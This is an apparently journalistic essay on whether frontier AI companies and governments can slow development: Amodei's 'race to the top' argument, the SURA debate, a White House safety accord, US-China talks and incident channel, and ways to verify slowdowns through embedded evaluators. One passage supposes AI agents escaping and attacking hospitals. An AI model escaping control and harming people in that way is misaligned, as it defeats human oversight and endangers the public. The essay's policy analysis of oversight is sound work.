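Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's lead spurs its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Amodei defends staying at the frontier as a way to create what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He admits in a footnote that the approach also works, though less powerfully, for a company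 that isn't in the lead. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic could fall back to second place, keep some of its good influence and do less to speed everyone up.

Häggström goes further and argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. This puts him on the side of those who support "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against SURA in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin replied in its defence. The difficulty with stopping unilaterally is that rivals may not slow down. Raising awareness is meant to address this, since a leading company that shut down in alarm would probably attract even more attention than Jacob Coxon did.

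### Washington's answer

In September, Trump, Bessent and Speaker Mike Johnson all refused to risk America's lead over China. Amodei had tried to answer this objection in advance by designing a slowdown that would preserve the lead, but the three men treated any slowdown as a threat to it.

At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei says it also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord could help companies keep promises about safety, but it doesn't include a promise to slow down. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

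Voters seem more willing to slow down than these officials are. In polls by Gallup, Fox News, Bryson Gillette and Change Research, majorities preferred caution to speed, though all four polls predate Amodei's essay. None of the questions specified how long a slowdown would last, so respondents may have had anything from six weeks to twenty years in mind. The questions also didn't include the option of a slowdown that kept America ahead. That option would probably be at least as popular as the slowdown in the Change Research poll, which a majority supported even if it meant America might lose its lead.

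The voters' preference may soon matter more, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. But Trump could veto a bill that required companies to slow down, and Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him.

### Talking to China

Xi Jinping visited the White House later in September, after American and Chinese officials had held preparatory talks on AI. Afterwards each government announced the dialogue and the incident channel that Bessent later described. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November". The agreement set no limit on what either country could build. *US-China AI cooperation and competition*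 (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant at the time to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi would "advance" it when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two presidents discussed AI there. But officials and technical experts do not seem to have held a separate session. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish basic safety rules and talked about superintelligence without discussing what the word meant. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

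In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the most definite result, an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. He said this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies still needed to keep their lead. The agreement restricts how armies use AI, so each country can comply while building more capable systems as fast as it likes.

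Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Amodei had asked for both measures in September. The US government has therefore acted more firmly on the competitive part of his plan than on the part about slowing down, though it had been restricting chips for years before he wrote.

Even the incident channel is unfinished. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel could still be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered the attack. Trump and Xi are due to meet again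 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Has anybody stepped back?

Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company has some freedom to wait despite competition, which disproves the strongest version of the claim that nobody can step back. But six weeks is a small test, and nobody yet knows whether rivals will use the time to overtake Anthropic, or whether Anthropic would wait again if they did.

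Amodei also writes that if he and his colleagues came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Someone certain that a worse developer would take over could still stop on principle, but would expect stopping to achieve little. Either Amodei thinks stopping could do some good, or he would refuse to help with a catastrophe he couldn't prevent.

The behaviour of the two governments is weaker evidence either way. Trump has refused to slow American companies down, which shows that an agreement is unlikely while he is president. It doesn't show that one is impossible, because he hasn't tried and failed. The difference may hardly matter to a company deciding what to do next month.

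### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they can't see what its staff do with the model before the public knows it exists, which is what a limit on self-improvement would restrict. Amodei therefore considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A group such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, could place people in several American companies, so that each company could check whether the others were keeping to the limit without learning their secrets. The evaluators would need a common measure of capability to decide which models the limit covered, and permission to report violations to rivals or a regulator.

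An agreement with China would be much harder to check. American companies would have to admit inspectors whom Beijing trusted, at a time when Anthropic is tightening its security to prevent theft of its models. The two countries might start by limiting the size of training runs, since they can observe large data centres from outside. But satellite photographs can't show whether a data centre's computers are being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

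The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that agreement among democracies would not be enough. It proposes a United Nations process on verification that draws on decades of arms control, and an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. These proposals would address the complaint that Amodei's plan puts one side in charge, but they would need the support of an American president who has just rejected global rules.

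How good the inspections have to be depends on what a cheat could gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secretly breaking an agreement is worth G if nobody notices and costs L if somebody does. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, cheating doesn't pay when

d > G/(G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 30, inspectors need to catch 25 per cent of cheats. If both governments believe that a few months' secret lead would let them dominate the world, G might be 300, and inspectors would have to catch 91 per cent. Imperfect inspections could therefore support an agreement between companies competing for customers, but might fail between governments that expect a single winner.
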